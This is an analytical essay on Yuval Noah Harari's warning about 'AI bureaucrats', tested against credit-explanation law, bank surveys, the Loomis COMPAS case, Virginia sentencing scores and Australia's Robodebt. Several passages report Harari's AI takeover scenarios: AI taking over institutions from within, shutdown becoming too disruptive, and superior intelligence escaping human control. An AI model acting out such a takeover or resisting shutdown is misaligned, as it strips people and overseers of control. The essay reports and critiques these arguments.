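# Yuval Noah Harari's warning about AI bureaucrats

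## What Harari said, from 2018 to 2026

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the author of *Sapiens*, *Homo Deus* and *Nexus*. His books have sold more than 50 million copies, according to the El País interview *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026). He has written about the dangers of AI since at least 2018, though he does not come from the AI industry. The World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) lists him as a research fellow of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that studies threats to human survival.

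Harari's best-known warning about AI is that humanity could lose control of its own institutions without any fighting, because banks, courts, employers and armies are handing decisions about people to software. He uses the term "AI bureaucrats" for AI systems that make or shape institutional decisions about people, such as those on loans, jail terms or benefits. He contrasts them with the robot rebellion, the film scenario in which machines seize power by force. The standard example is *The Terminator* (1984), in which Skynet, a military computer network, turns on its makers, starts a nuclear war and sends armed robots after the survivors.

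The refused loan, the bureaucrats and the loss of control to a superior intelligence appear in different texts by Harari from different years, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

### The refused loan

Harari's loan example appears to go back to *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), in which a bank can tell a rejected customer only that the algorithm refused. Institutions already use algorithms to decide which loan applicants to approve or deny, according to *AI & Decision-Making*, Shortform's reader's guide to the book. Harari adds that when the customer asks why, nobody at the bank knows.

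In 2018 Harari still took armed machines seriously. Worrall (2018), in *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?*, an article for National Geographic, noted that Harari, in the same book, expected an arms race involving killer robots. That is compatible with his later view, since a weapon that picks targets for the army that owns it is not rebelling. The political danger he saw at the time also left people in power, though very few of them. Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for The Atlantic, warned that AI could erode the practical advantages of democracy, and the magazine's summary added that it would "further concentrate power among a small elite".

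*Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, returns to the loan in a discussion of democratic accountability. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Harari observes that algorithms increasingly make decisions about college admissions, loans and prison sentences (he also discusses Loomis, a Wisconsin sentencing case), and worries that citizens and courts cannot hold to account what they cannot understand. The European Union tried to address this problem in its data-protection law, the GDPR, with a "right to an explanation", which he discusses on page 331. He doubts that anyone can honour such a right. His evidence is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016 by playing in a way that no human had taught it. This is weak evidence about banks, because AlphaGo's makers needed a system that complex to win, whereas a lender can choose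 a simpler model if it has to explain the results.

### The debate with Suleyman

Between the two books, Harari published an essay in The Economist, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system* (28 April 2023). He observed that people had so far feared machines that use physical means to kill, enslave or replace them, but he thought the new threat came through language. Econlib, an economics site that found the essay more sophisticated than the usual Luddite scare, quoted his examples, including mass-produced fake news in the 2024 American election and cults whose scriptures no human wrote. Harari was already treating robots as the wrong thing to fear, but he contrasted them with machines that tell stories rather than with AI bureaucrats, as he later would.

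On 11 September 2023 The Economist brought Harari together in London with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI. *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023), The Economist's recording of their debate, does not mention AI bureaucrats or a refused loan. Suleyman predicted that within five years an AI system could do most of the work of turning $100,000 into a new product, including researching the market, negotiating with a manufacturer and collecting the revenue. Harari replied that this described the end of human-dominated history. He meant that power would pass to a non-human intelligence, not necessarily that humans would die out.

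Harari's own example of a catastrophe was financial. He recalled that before the crash of 2007–2008, Wall Street mathematicians had invented credit products that only a handful of people understood, so nobody regulated them and almost nobody saw the crash coming. He then imagined an AI inventing a class of financial devices whose mathematics no human can understand. The devices earn billions, then bring down the world economy, and no prime minister or finance minister can find out what is happening. In an undated talk transcribed on archive.tw, he tells a smaller version of the story, in which an algorithm warns a prime minister of a financial crisis and prescribes a remedy but cannot explain it, because no human brain can analyse the data. The algorithm is then "running the show", although the prime minister still holds office.

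These scenes put a head of government in the place of the bank's customer. But the historical precedent is weaker than Harari suggests. By his own account, some people understood the financial products of 2007, and regulators could have asked them. Supervision failed then, and the mathematics involved had been written by humans.

Harari and Suleyman disagreed most openly over Harari's comparison of AI to an alien fleet that will reach Earth in five years, perhaps with a cure for cancer, except that these aliens come from a laboratory. Suleyman called this "an unhelpful characterization". He said an alien has agency by default, while AI systems would be tools for "narrow settings". Harari answered that potential agency was frightening enough, because it would be very hard to stop something more intelligent than its makers from developing it. Their views were closer than this exchange suggests.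 A few minutes earlier in The Economist's debate, Suleyman had himself named autonomy and self-improvement as dangerous capabilities, which companies should explore only under licence and with independent oversight. Harari was describing AI that week as an alien rather than a bureaucrat. A day after the debate, Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, reported in Fortune his warning that AI could wipe humanity out.

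Suleyman has since become head of Microsoft AI, and he and Harari talked again for a Microsoft magazine. The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), published on 18 November, presents the conversation as being about whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to understand. Kalaycı (2026), in *Harari ve Suleyman’ın Yapay Zekâ Beklentisi*, a hostile Turkish commentary, complained that Harari and Suleyman now share an ideology.

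### The argument about bureaucrats

Harari began warning about AI bureaucrats in the autumn of 2024, while promoting *Nexus*. He set out the full argument that October in *Beware the AI bureaucrats*, an essay for the Financial Times (Harari, 2024).

Harari argues that people evolved to fear predators, and the Terminator is a predator. Bureaucracy is only about 5,000 years old, so nobody has an instinct against "death by document". He considers a robot rebellion "extremely unlikely to happen any time soon", because the AI systems of 2024 are "idiot savants" that are good at chess, protein folding or composing text but lack the general intelligence to raise an army and seize a country.

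Harari then turns to the history of ownership. Before writing, you owned a field if your neighbours agreed that you did, and they might let you farm it but not sell it to a stranger. Kings found it hard to raise taxes because they couldn't remember who owned which field in hundreds of distant villages. Mesopotamian scribes changed this by recording ownership on clay tablets. Owning a field came to mean that a tablet named you as its owner. Someone with the right tablet could win in court against neighbours who had picked the fruit for years, even if the whole village knew the land was theirs. Owners could now sell without asking anyone, and states could collect taxes and use them to pay soldiers. Power moved towards the tax-collectors, accountants, archivists and lawyers who handled the documents, whom Harari calls the plumbers of the information network.

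Harari generalises from this that bureaucracy is an artificial environment in which mastery of one small field is enough to affect the wider world. A corporate lawyer in the savannah is weaker than any lion, but once a legal system is built around the savannah, she is stronger than all the lions together, because their survival depends on paperwork. An AI system that could never survive in the wild can likewise wield great power inside a bank or a ministry, and Harari expects it to outdo any human lawyer there. He predicts that millions of AI bureaucrats will decide who gets a loan, a university place or a job, who goes to jail and whose home the air force bombs. He concludes that AI has no reason to rebel against a system it can "take over from within".

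Harari grants that these systems may make institutions more efficient and "even more fair", and that they could bring better healthcare, education and justice. His example of things going wrong is social media, where algorithms given the narrow goal of holding users' attention learnt to spread hate and fear. He says almost nothing about unexplained decisions. He comes closest when he remarks that Kafka's *The Trial* is a better guide to the future than *The Terminator*, but the court in Kafka's novel keeps the charge secret from the accused man without using any machine. The essay is about who holds power, and its argument would apply equally to a perfectly transparent AI banker.

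The comparison with lawyers is the weakest part of the argument, because a lawyer has a client who can dismiss her, just as the tax-collectors of Mesopotamia had a king. Their skill with documents gave them influence, sometimes a great deal, but the authority they exercised belonged to someone else. For AI systems to take over an institution, the people in charge must lose the ability or the will to dismiss them. Harari addressed this objection that same autumn in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema. Gardels said that technology companies promise to shut their models down if they become too powerful. Harari thought this would work for a malfunction in one company or one model, but not once billions of AI bureaucrats run hospitals, schools and armies, any more than someone a century ago could have switched off the Industrial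 Revolution because of the smoke. In the takeover he has in mind, institutions keep the formal power to dismiss the software but depend on it so much that using that power becomes too disruptive.

In the same interview, Harari gave his most careful example, the Israeli army's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. He had spent months trying to find out how this worked. One camp told him that soldiers did what the system recommended, with very little checking. The other insisted that analysts reviewed each target thoroughly before anyone fired. He did not know whom to believe, and suspected that practice varied with the phase of the war. Both camps agreed that people pulled the trigger, but they disagreed about whether human oversight, in which a person can review and overrule what a system recommends, was real or had become a formality.

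Editors stated the claim more strongly than Harari did. The Guardian introduced Harari (2024), *‘Never Summon a Power You Can’t Control’*, an extract from the book, by telling readers to forget gun-toting robots because the reality was far more dangerous. Gardels, *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, an account of a public conversation in Los Angeles that September, ran under the line "Banal AI bureaucrats, not rogue robots, are the real danger". Duncan's review in The New York Times, *Pulling Back the Silicon Curtain*, also said that the threats are not the ones filmmakers visualise. Harari can be as blunt ("it's the AI bureaucrats, not the Terminators", he told Gardels), but he set the robot rebellion aside because he judged that the technology was not there yet in 2024, a date the summaries omit.

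### What changed in 2026

Harari was still warning about AI bureaucrats in 2026. He again discussed AI bankers and judges in his Tanner lecture at Oxford in May, and in July he repeated to Jiménez Barca that AI is an agent and not just a tool, since a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or murder someone. He also returned to the human winners he had described in 2018. According to the summary of *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview in the Slovenian weekly Mladina, people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots.

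But he now also spoke plainly of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over society against human wishes, by force or by other means. In August he discussed Elon Musk's forecasts with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, in an interview that appeared in Russian as ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026). He said that AI will take over within ten years on the present course, but he denied that this was inevitable and accused executives who say it is of avoiding their responsibility. He estimated that we could have passed some critical thresholds as early as 2028, a date that El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) used in its headline.

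Finance was again his main example. He had told the IMF (2024) that AI can invent new financial devices by itself, and in 2026 he described how people would hand finance over to it. He said few people understand the bond market because it involves masses of data and difficult mathematics. AI can handle both easily, so people will let it make more and more of their financial decisions. It will then devise instruments far more complicated than bonds and shares, until humans understand finance about as well as cows understand the shares and chequebooks that govern their lives. Minton Beddoes objected that people would surely lose trust in such a system, as they did in 2008. Harari answered that they may shift their trust instead of losing it. He said people who distrust bankers already trust the algorithms behind cryptocurrencies, and people who distrust editors get their news from an automated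 feed.

Harari went further in a conversation with the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa in London on 5 October. According to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said he knows of no case, in history or in evolution, of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. Chickens, for example, do not control humans. "Right now, we are still in control," he said. He asked for an end to the race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, but not for a halt to all AI, which he thinks can do much good in medicine and transport.

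This argument differs from the one in the 2024 essay. The lawyer in the savannah shows how a system with one narrow skill can become powerful because of where people put it. The chickens show, at most, that a superior mind cannot be kept under control no matter where people put it. A reader can accept the first argument and reject the second, because a judge who follows a crude risk score has yielded to a system with almost no intelligence. The second argument was not new. Harari had raised it against Suleyman in 2023, and even in the Noema interview he expected AI to grow from an amoeba into a Tyrannosaurus by 2040 or 2050. In 2026 he made it his main argument and gave an earlier date.

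### Three meanings of "unaccountable"

The bank that turns a customer down without giving a reason is unaccountable, but "unaccountable" can describe three different situations, and Harari moves between them. The first is an inscrutable decision, where nobody can state the reasons, including the people who built and run the system. Harari has this in mind with AlphaGo and with the financial devices that no minister can follow. The second is withheld reasons, where somebody could state the reasons but the bank or its software supplier does not disclose them, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to save the cost of answering. The third is a decision without appeal, where nobody with the power to correct the decision will review it, whether or not anyone knows the reasons. This is the real subject of his remarks about the plug that nobody can pull and of the dispute over targets in Gaza.

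The remedies differ as well. An inscrutable decision calls for different software, or at least better tools to examine it. If a company has reasons but withholds them, legislators can force it to disclose them. If a decision can't be appealed, an explanation is of little use until some official has the time and authority to change the result. A branch manager may overrule a model she does not understand and grant the loan, while a bank may send a rejected customer a complete and accurate list of reasons and never reconsider the application.

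## Refused loans: what lenders can and must explain

The bank in Harari's example could have told the rejected customer exactly why it refused the loan if it had used a scorecard, the oldest kind of credit-scoring software. A scorecard awards points for each fact about an applicant, adds them up and compares the total with a cutoff. Anyone who has the scorecard can redo the sum by hand and see where the applicant fell short.

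Consider an invented applicant at a lender that requires 260 points.

| Factor | Points earned | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of existing credit | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Debt against income | 45 | 100 | 55 |
| Age of accounts | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Payment history | 110 | 150 | 40 |
| Total | 225 | 450 | 225 |

She misses the cutoff by 35 points. The last column ranks the reasons, with her heavy use of existing credit at the top. The lender can also tell her that 35 more points on any of the four factors would have reversed the refusal. She might gain them on credit use by paying off part of a card balance, but she can do nothing this month about the age of her accounts.

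Even here the lender has to choose whom to compare her with. The table uses a perfect applicant. Suppose instead that the lender uses its typical successful customer, who earns 85 points for credit use, 70 for debt, 35 for age of accounts and 140 for payment history. She then falls short by 45, 25, 5 and 30. Payment history rises from last place to second, and age of accounts drops to last, its shortfall down from 50 points to 5. Both rankings are accurate, but a lender that gives only two or three reasons will give different ones depending on which ranking it uses.

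### Factors that act together

Machine-learning models can also respond to combinations of factors, which are harder to explain. Suppose a model deducts 40 points only when an applicant is close to her credit limit and has also just opened a new account. She would get all 40 points back if either condition were absent. Each factor therefore seems to account for the whole loss, and the two explanations add up to 80 points, twice the actual deduction.

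The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, avoids this double counting. It introduces the factors one at a time, in every possible order, notes how much the score changes as each one arrives, and takes the average for each factor. With two factors there are two orders. If the high balance comes first, nothing happens until the new account arrives and costs 40 points. If the new account comes first, the high balance costs 40. Each factor costs nothing in one order and 40 in the other, so each has a Shapley value of 20 points lost. For factor *i* among *n* factors, the general formula is

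φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs through every set of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in that set, and v(S) is the score when only those factors are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before *i*. Thirty factors produce more than a billion sets, so software uses shortcuts.

The values of 20 and 40 both describe the model correctly, but they would lead the applicant to different conclusions. Suppose the model gave her 225 points. Fixing either problem would raise her score to 265 and get her the loan. But if a letter told her that each problem took off 20 points, she could reasonably conclude that fixing one would leave her at 245, still refused. Now suppose another model deducts 40 points if either problem is present and nothing extra for both. The Shapley values are again 20 each, so she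 would get the same explanation, but she would have to fix both problems to gain any points.

These decisions are not inscrutable in Harari's sense, because a lender with access to the model can change one fact about the applicant, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes. A real model may contain hundreds of interacting factors, in which case any short list of reasons will leave a lot out. The lender may also not know why people with a certain combination of habits tend to default, but the same can be true of a scorecard if its points come from past repayment records rather than a theory of why people default.

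### The American duty to give reasons

In the US, Harari's bank would be breaking the law. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons in writing, or to tell them how to get those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, summarised the rules in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons and describe the factors they actually used. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain refusals, and to help customers improve their credit or correct mistakes in their files.

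Regulation B requires a lender to disclose which factors led to a refusal, but the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. A lawful letter may therefore still leave her baffled. This limit matters for Harari's argument because his doubts about explanation concern why a system prefers one thing to another.

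The CFPB wrote the 2022 circular because some lenders had begun to use models so complex that the lenders could not accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. Under the circular, a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own methods is no defense. A footnote covers programs that estimate afterwards which factors mattered. These only approximate the model, and lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. The circular is better evidence for Harari's warning than AlphaGo is, because in it a financial regulator accepted that credit models could be this opaque.

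In a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (published in the Federal Register in April 2024), the CFPB considered whether lenders using AI may rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms. Regulation B already included a warning against careless use of that list. A lender does not comply with the law by ticking the closest reason when the true one is missing from the form.

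On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said that it would not rely on the guidance during its review and was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. The circulars were never binding, and withdrawing them did not repeal the Act or the regulation they interpreted, so a lender in December 2026 must still give a rejected applicant specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB is now less likely to check, although it noted in the withdrawal that the states and other federal agencies have overlapping powers.

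Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes three major changes, none of which concerns refusal letters, but one affects what a customer can do with them. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not cover practices that look neutral but harm a protected group more than others. If a letter reveals that a lender marks people down for something much more common in one ethnic group, the applicant will know the reason but will find it harder to challenge under this law.

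### European rights

European law gives customers a right to an explanation too, and in 2025 the EU's highest court had to decide what that right requires when a company claims secrecy. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case. When she asked for an explanation, the agency resisted, partly by citing trade secrets, according to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) by the European consumer organisation BEUC.

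The Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the customer on 27 February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. BEUC quotes the court as requiring the agency to explain, in an intelligible form, the "procedure and principles" it actually used to reach her result. The agency does not have to hand over its algorithm. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a business secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the agency's, according to the Swiss legal commentary CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* (a translated title, in which "must not" means "need not").

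Unlike Harari, the court evidently thinks a credit agency can honour a right to an explanation, because it ordered one to do so. This does not prove that every agency can comply. The agency pleaded trade secrets and did not rest its case on the claim that nobody could understand the system. A company that pleads trade secrets is normally protecting something it knows, though this agency may have been protecting the formula rather than the reasons for this particular result.

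Another obstacle, which Harari's story of a single bank leaves out, was that two organisations were involved. The mobile operator could have given her the contract, but only the agency had the reasons for the refusal. In such cases, the people a customer deals with may honestly not know why she was refused, even though the agency does.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also gives people the right to ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain its role in a decision and the main elements of that decision (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This covers decisions that a lender takes "on the basis of" the system's output, so a bank apparently cannot avoid the duty by having an employee sign the refusal. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. BEUC concludes that the data-protection right comes first wherever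 both could apply.

Going by its wording, the AI Act has applied Article 86 since 2 August 2026, even though the EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the high-risk requirements for a list of uses that includes credit assessment to 2 December 2027, but kept 2 August 2026 as the general start date. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date as unchanged.

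But a lender has at least two arguments against a customer who invokes the article today. The EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the lender can say that its credit model does not yet count as high-risk. It can also point to the amended Article 111, which exempts systems already in use before the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. If courts accept the second argument, a private bank that keeps its present model unchanged could stay outside Article 86 well after 2027. Customers would then have to rely on the right the Austrian woman used.

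### What financial firms admit

Laws set out what lenders owe their customers but give little information about what happens inside a bank. The best figures on that come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. 118 firms responded, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three-quarters of the firms already used AI.

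The firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI, but fully autonomous decisions in only 2%. Harari's AI banker, deciding without a human, was therefore rare, at least as firms described their own systems. However, these percentages cover everything from fraud detection to IT support. Retail banking made up 11% of all uses, and the Bank of England did not publish a separate figure for loan decisions. The answers also describe how firms designed their systems, so they would not reveal whether a human reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen.

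In the survey, 46% of the firms that used AI or planned to said they had only a "partial understanding" of the technologies they used, against 34% that claimed a complete one. The Bank of England attributes this largely to models that firms bought from outside, which they understood less well than those they had built, so the figures support Harari less than they first appear to. Outside suppliers provided a third of all uses in 2024, up from 17% two years earlier. A bank may not understand a product it has bought because the model is mathematically opaque, or because the supplier will not tell it more. In the second case the reasons exist, and the bank could require the supplier to disclose them in the contract.

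The most common type of model, at 32% of uses, was gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Nobody can understand such a model at a glance, but a bank can rerun it with one fact changed. Among firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method, and 64% used Shapley values. As the two invented models above show, a Shapley value does not guarantee that a firm can give a customer good advice.

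Harari's description better fits foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, which do not work from a fixed list of factors with points attached. They accounted for 17% of AI uses in the survey. Firms rated 12% of those as highly important, and 18% of the highly important ones were in retail banking. That is fewer than four in every thousand uses of AI, and not all of them would have been loan decisions. The survey is two years old, and firms expected their use of AI to more than double within three years, so the share may well have grown.

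### Whether bank staff correct the machine

If few systems decide entirely alone, a lot depends on the people who are supposed to check them. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany on lending and hiring scenarios. Some received recommendations from a generic AI system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair.

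The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not stop it from discriminating. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the project, concluded that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

In an earlier account, however, the same unit reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024). Both statements can be true, since people may follow two systems equally often but neither very often, but they suggest different problems. An employee who defers to a biased system does not correct its bias, while one who ignores it may be replacing its prejudices with their own. The second possibility fits badly with Harari's picture of humans gradually yielding to the machine, though the applicant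 may still be treated unfairly.

The design of the task may explain part of the result. A loan officer sees one application at a time, and bias usually shows only in the pattern across hundreds. A bank that wanted to catch it would do better to have someone study the totals than to have a second person review each file. The experiment is also limited because participants worked through scenarios, with no real customer waiting for an answer. It did not test appeals, in which a refused applicant comes back with proof that her file contains an error. An employee who misses a bias nobody has mentioned might still correct a mistake that somebody points out.

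### Why the customer gets no answer

Of the three meanings of "unaccountable", the one that best fits refused loans is that the reasons are withheld. The Austrian agency cited secrecy, and British firms had the most trouble understanding software that belonged to someone else. A model's decisions can be inscrutable, and the CFPB has warned lenders not to use models they cannot explain. But choosing such a model is a business decision, and a regulator can forbid it. Harari is right that a customer may find nobody at the bank who can help her, but he is probably wrong that the usual cause is an inscrutable model.

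Decisions without appeal are the harder problem to solve. EU data-protection law lets people contest an automated decision, which is why the judges insisted on an explanation that the customer could use. The American duties that the CFPB listed require lenders to give reasons, which help an applicant find a mistake but do not oblige the lender to reconsider her application.

A refused applicant can usually try another lender, so a refusal is less final than one from a court or a welfare office. Trying again helps less if the next lender has bought the same model. The Bank of England found that the three most-used outside suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all the suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Those figures cover all kinds of AI, not just credit scoring, but if lending becomes similarly concentrated, five banks could refuse an applicant based on the same model.

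## Courts and welfare agencies: case reports and field studies

Mistakes by courts and welfare agencies can take away people's freedom or their rent money. These mistakes are also better documented than refused loans, because judges publish their opinions and governments sometimes hold inquiries.

### A secret score in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis, whose case Harari discusses in *Nexus*, pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. They dropped the charges related to the shooting on the understanding that the judge could still consider them. The judge also received a report containing scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its ten-point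 scales. The judge told him so, ruled out probation and imposed two consecutive sentences totaling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information. He could not check the score, because the program's maker, Northpointe, treated the weight it gave each factor as a trade secret. He also objected that the program judged him by a group's record and took his sex into account. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's opinion, shows that the judge and both sides knew little about how the program worked. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men. The two sides disputed this because the method was secret. An expert for the defence testified that the judge did not know whether the comparison group came from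 Wisconsin, New York or California.

The court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge, could check the 21 questions and answers about his record (one of which listed 12 earlier arrests), and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. This addresses only part of his complaint. A defendant can correct the number of arrests, but he can hardly argue that the program gives them too much weight if nobody will tell him how much weight it gives them.

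The court restricted how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Every report with a COMPAS score must also warn judges that the method is secret, that some studies have questioned how it treats minority offenders, and that nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

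Loomis still lost his appeal. The sentencing judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". The judge may have been right, but a judge who has already seen a score cannot easily know what he would have done without it. He also said this only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and at the original hearing he had listed the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation.

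Northpointe knew how its program, COMPAS, weighed the factors behind Loomis's score, but withheld that information. The secret may not have been worth much. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) notes that other researchers have matched the accuracy of COMPAS, which can use 136 facts about a defendant, with tools that use only two. This suggests that a court could insist on a tool it can understand and lose little accuracy, even though COMPAS itself is not simple.

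### What Virginia's judges did with a public score

Stevenson and Doleac's own study is about Virginia, where the risk score was never secret. In July 2002 the state introduced a checklist for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for factors such as age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. Virginia wanted to keep 25% of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so it set the cutoff to select those with the lowest scores. For them, the judge's form has a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment, such as probation, but the judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

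Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the box made a difference by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with defendants just above it. Their scores differ by only a point or so and they are otherwise much alike, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff is probably due to the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the scores influenced judges, but not very strongly, since judges diverted fewer than half of the defendants whom the form recommended for diversion.

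In a second comparison, Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the scheme had an overall effect by comparing changes in sentences after 2002 for eligible defendants and for defendants the checklist did not cover. Total incarceration stayed the same because harsher sentences for people with high scores cancelled out milder ones for people with low scores. If the scores had helped judges lock up the right people, reoffending should have fallen, but there was no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

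Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the checklist gives them high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by 4. The judges were pursuing an aim that the checklist left out, which is a good reason for having a judge. But according to the journal version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), following every recommendation would have reduced total incarceration, though young defendants would have received longer sentences.

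Judges' discretion looks worse on race. The 2019 paper found no effect on racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, which also found less jail time for low-risk offenders and apparent discrimination against black ones.

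Harari expects officials to hand their decisions over to software gradually. Virginia's judges did almost the reverse, starting with moderate interest in the software and then losing it. This is evidence against him, but it comes from an old and rather weak tool. Even a better model that Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, and judges might defer more to a system that was plainly better than they were. Most cases also end in guilty pleas, often after bargaining in which prosecutors already know the score, so lawyers made some of the decisions that the study attributes to judges.

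Virginia used another checklist to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders, but sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, but could not prove, that a low score protects a judge politically if the offender she releases commits another crime. If they are right, a judge can keep all her authority and still use a score to avoid blame, a kind of unaccountability that Harari's account of AI bureaucrats does not cover.

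### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used simple arithmetic rather than prediction. The Department of Human Services divided a benefit recipient's income from tax records evenly across the fortnights of the review period, then compared this average with the income the recipient had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the system identified a possible overpayment.

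A hypothetical woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total, and nothing in the other 13. She claims benefits only when she has no work, and truthfully reports no income. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she didn't work. In this example, the benefit is an invented A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, also invented figures.

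| | Her actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in an empty fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due for that fortnight | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit due for all 13 | A$7,800 | A$2,600 |

She lawfully received A$7,800, but the system calculates that she owes A$5,200. Every figure in the calculation was correct. The method would have given the right answer for someone who earned a steady A$1,000 a fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia said in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that this should have been obvious to the senior officials and the minister in charge.

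The department required the recipient to explain the A$5,200 discrepancy, and if she did not send enough information, it decided that she owed the money. It could then take the sum out of her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. This reversed the usual burden of proof, which falls on the creditor. An officer who had simply investigated the discrepancy would have done little harm. By this method the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that at least three suicides resulted from the scheme and was confident that there had been other such tragedies, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*.

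In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that the law called for a person's actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

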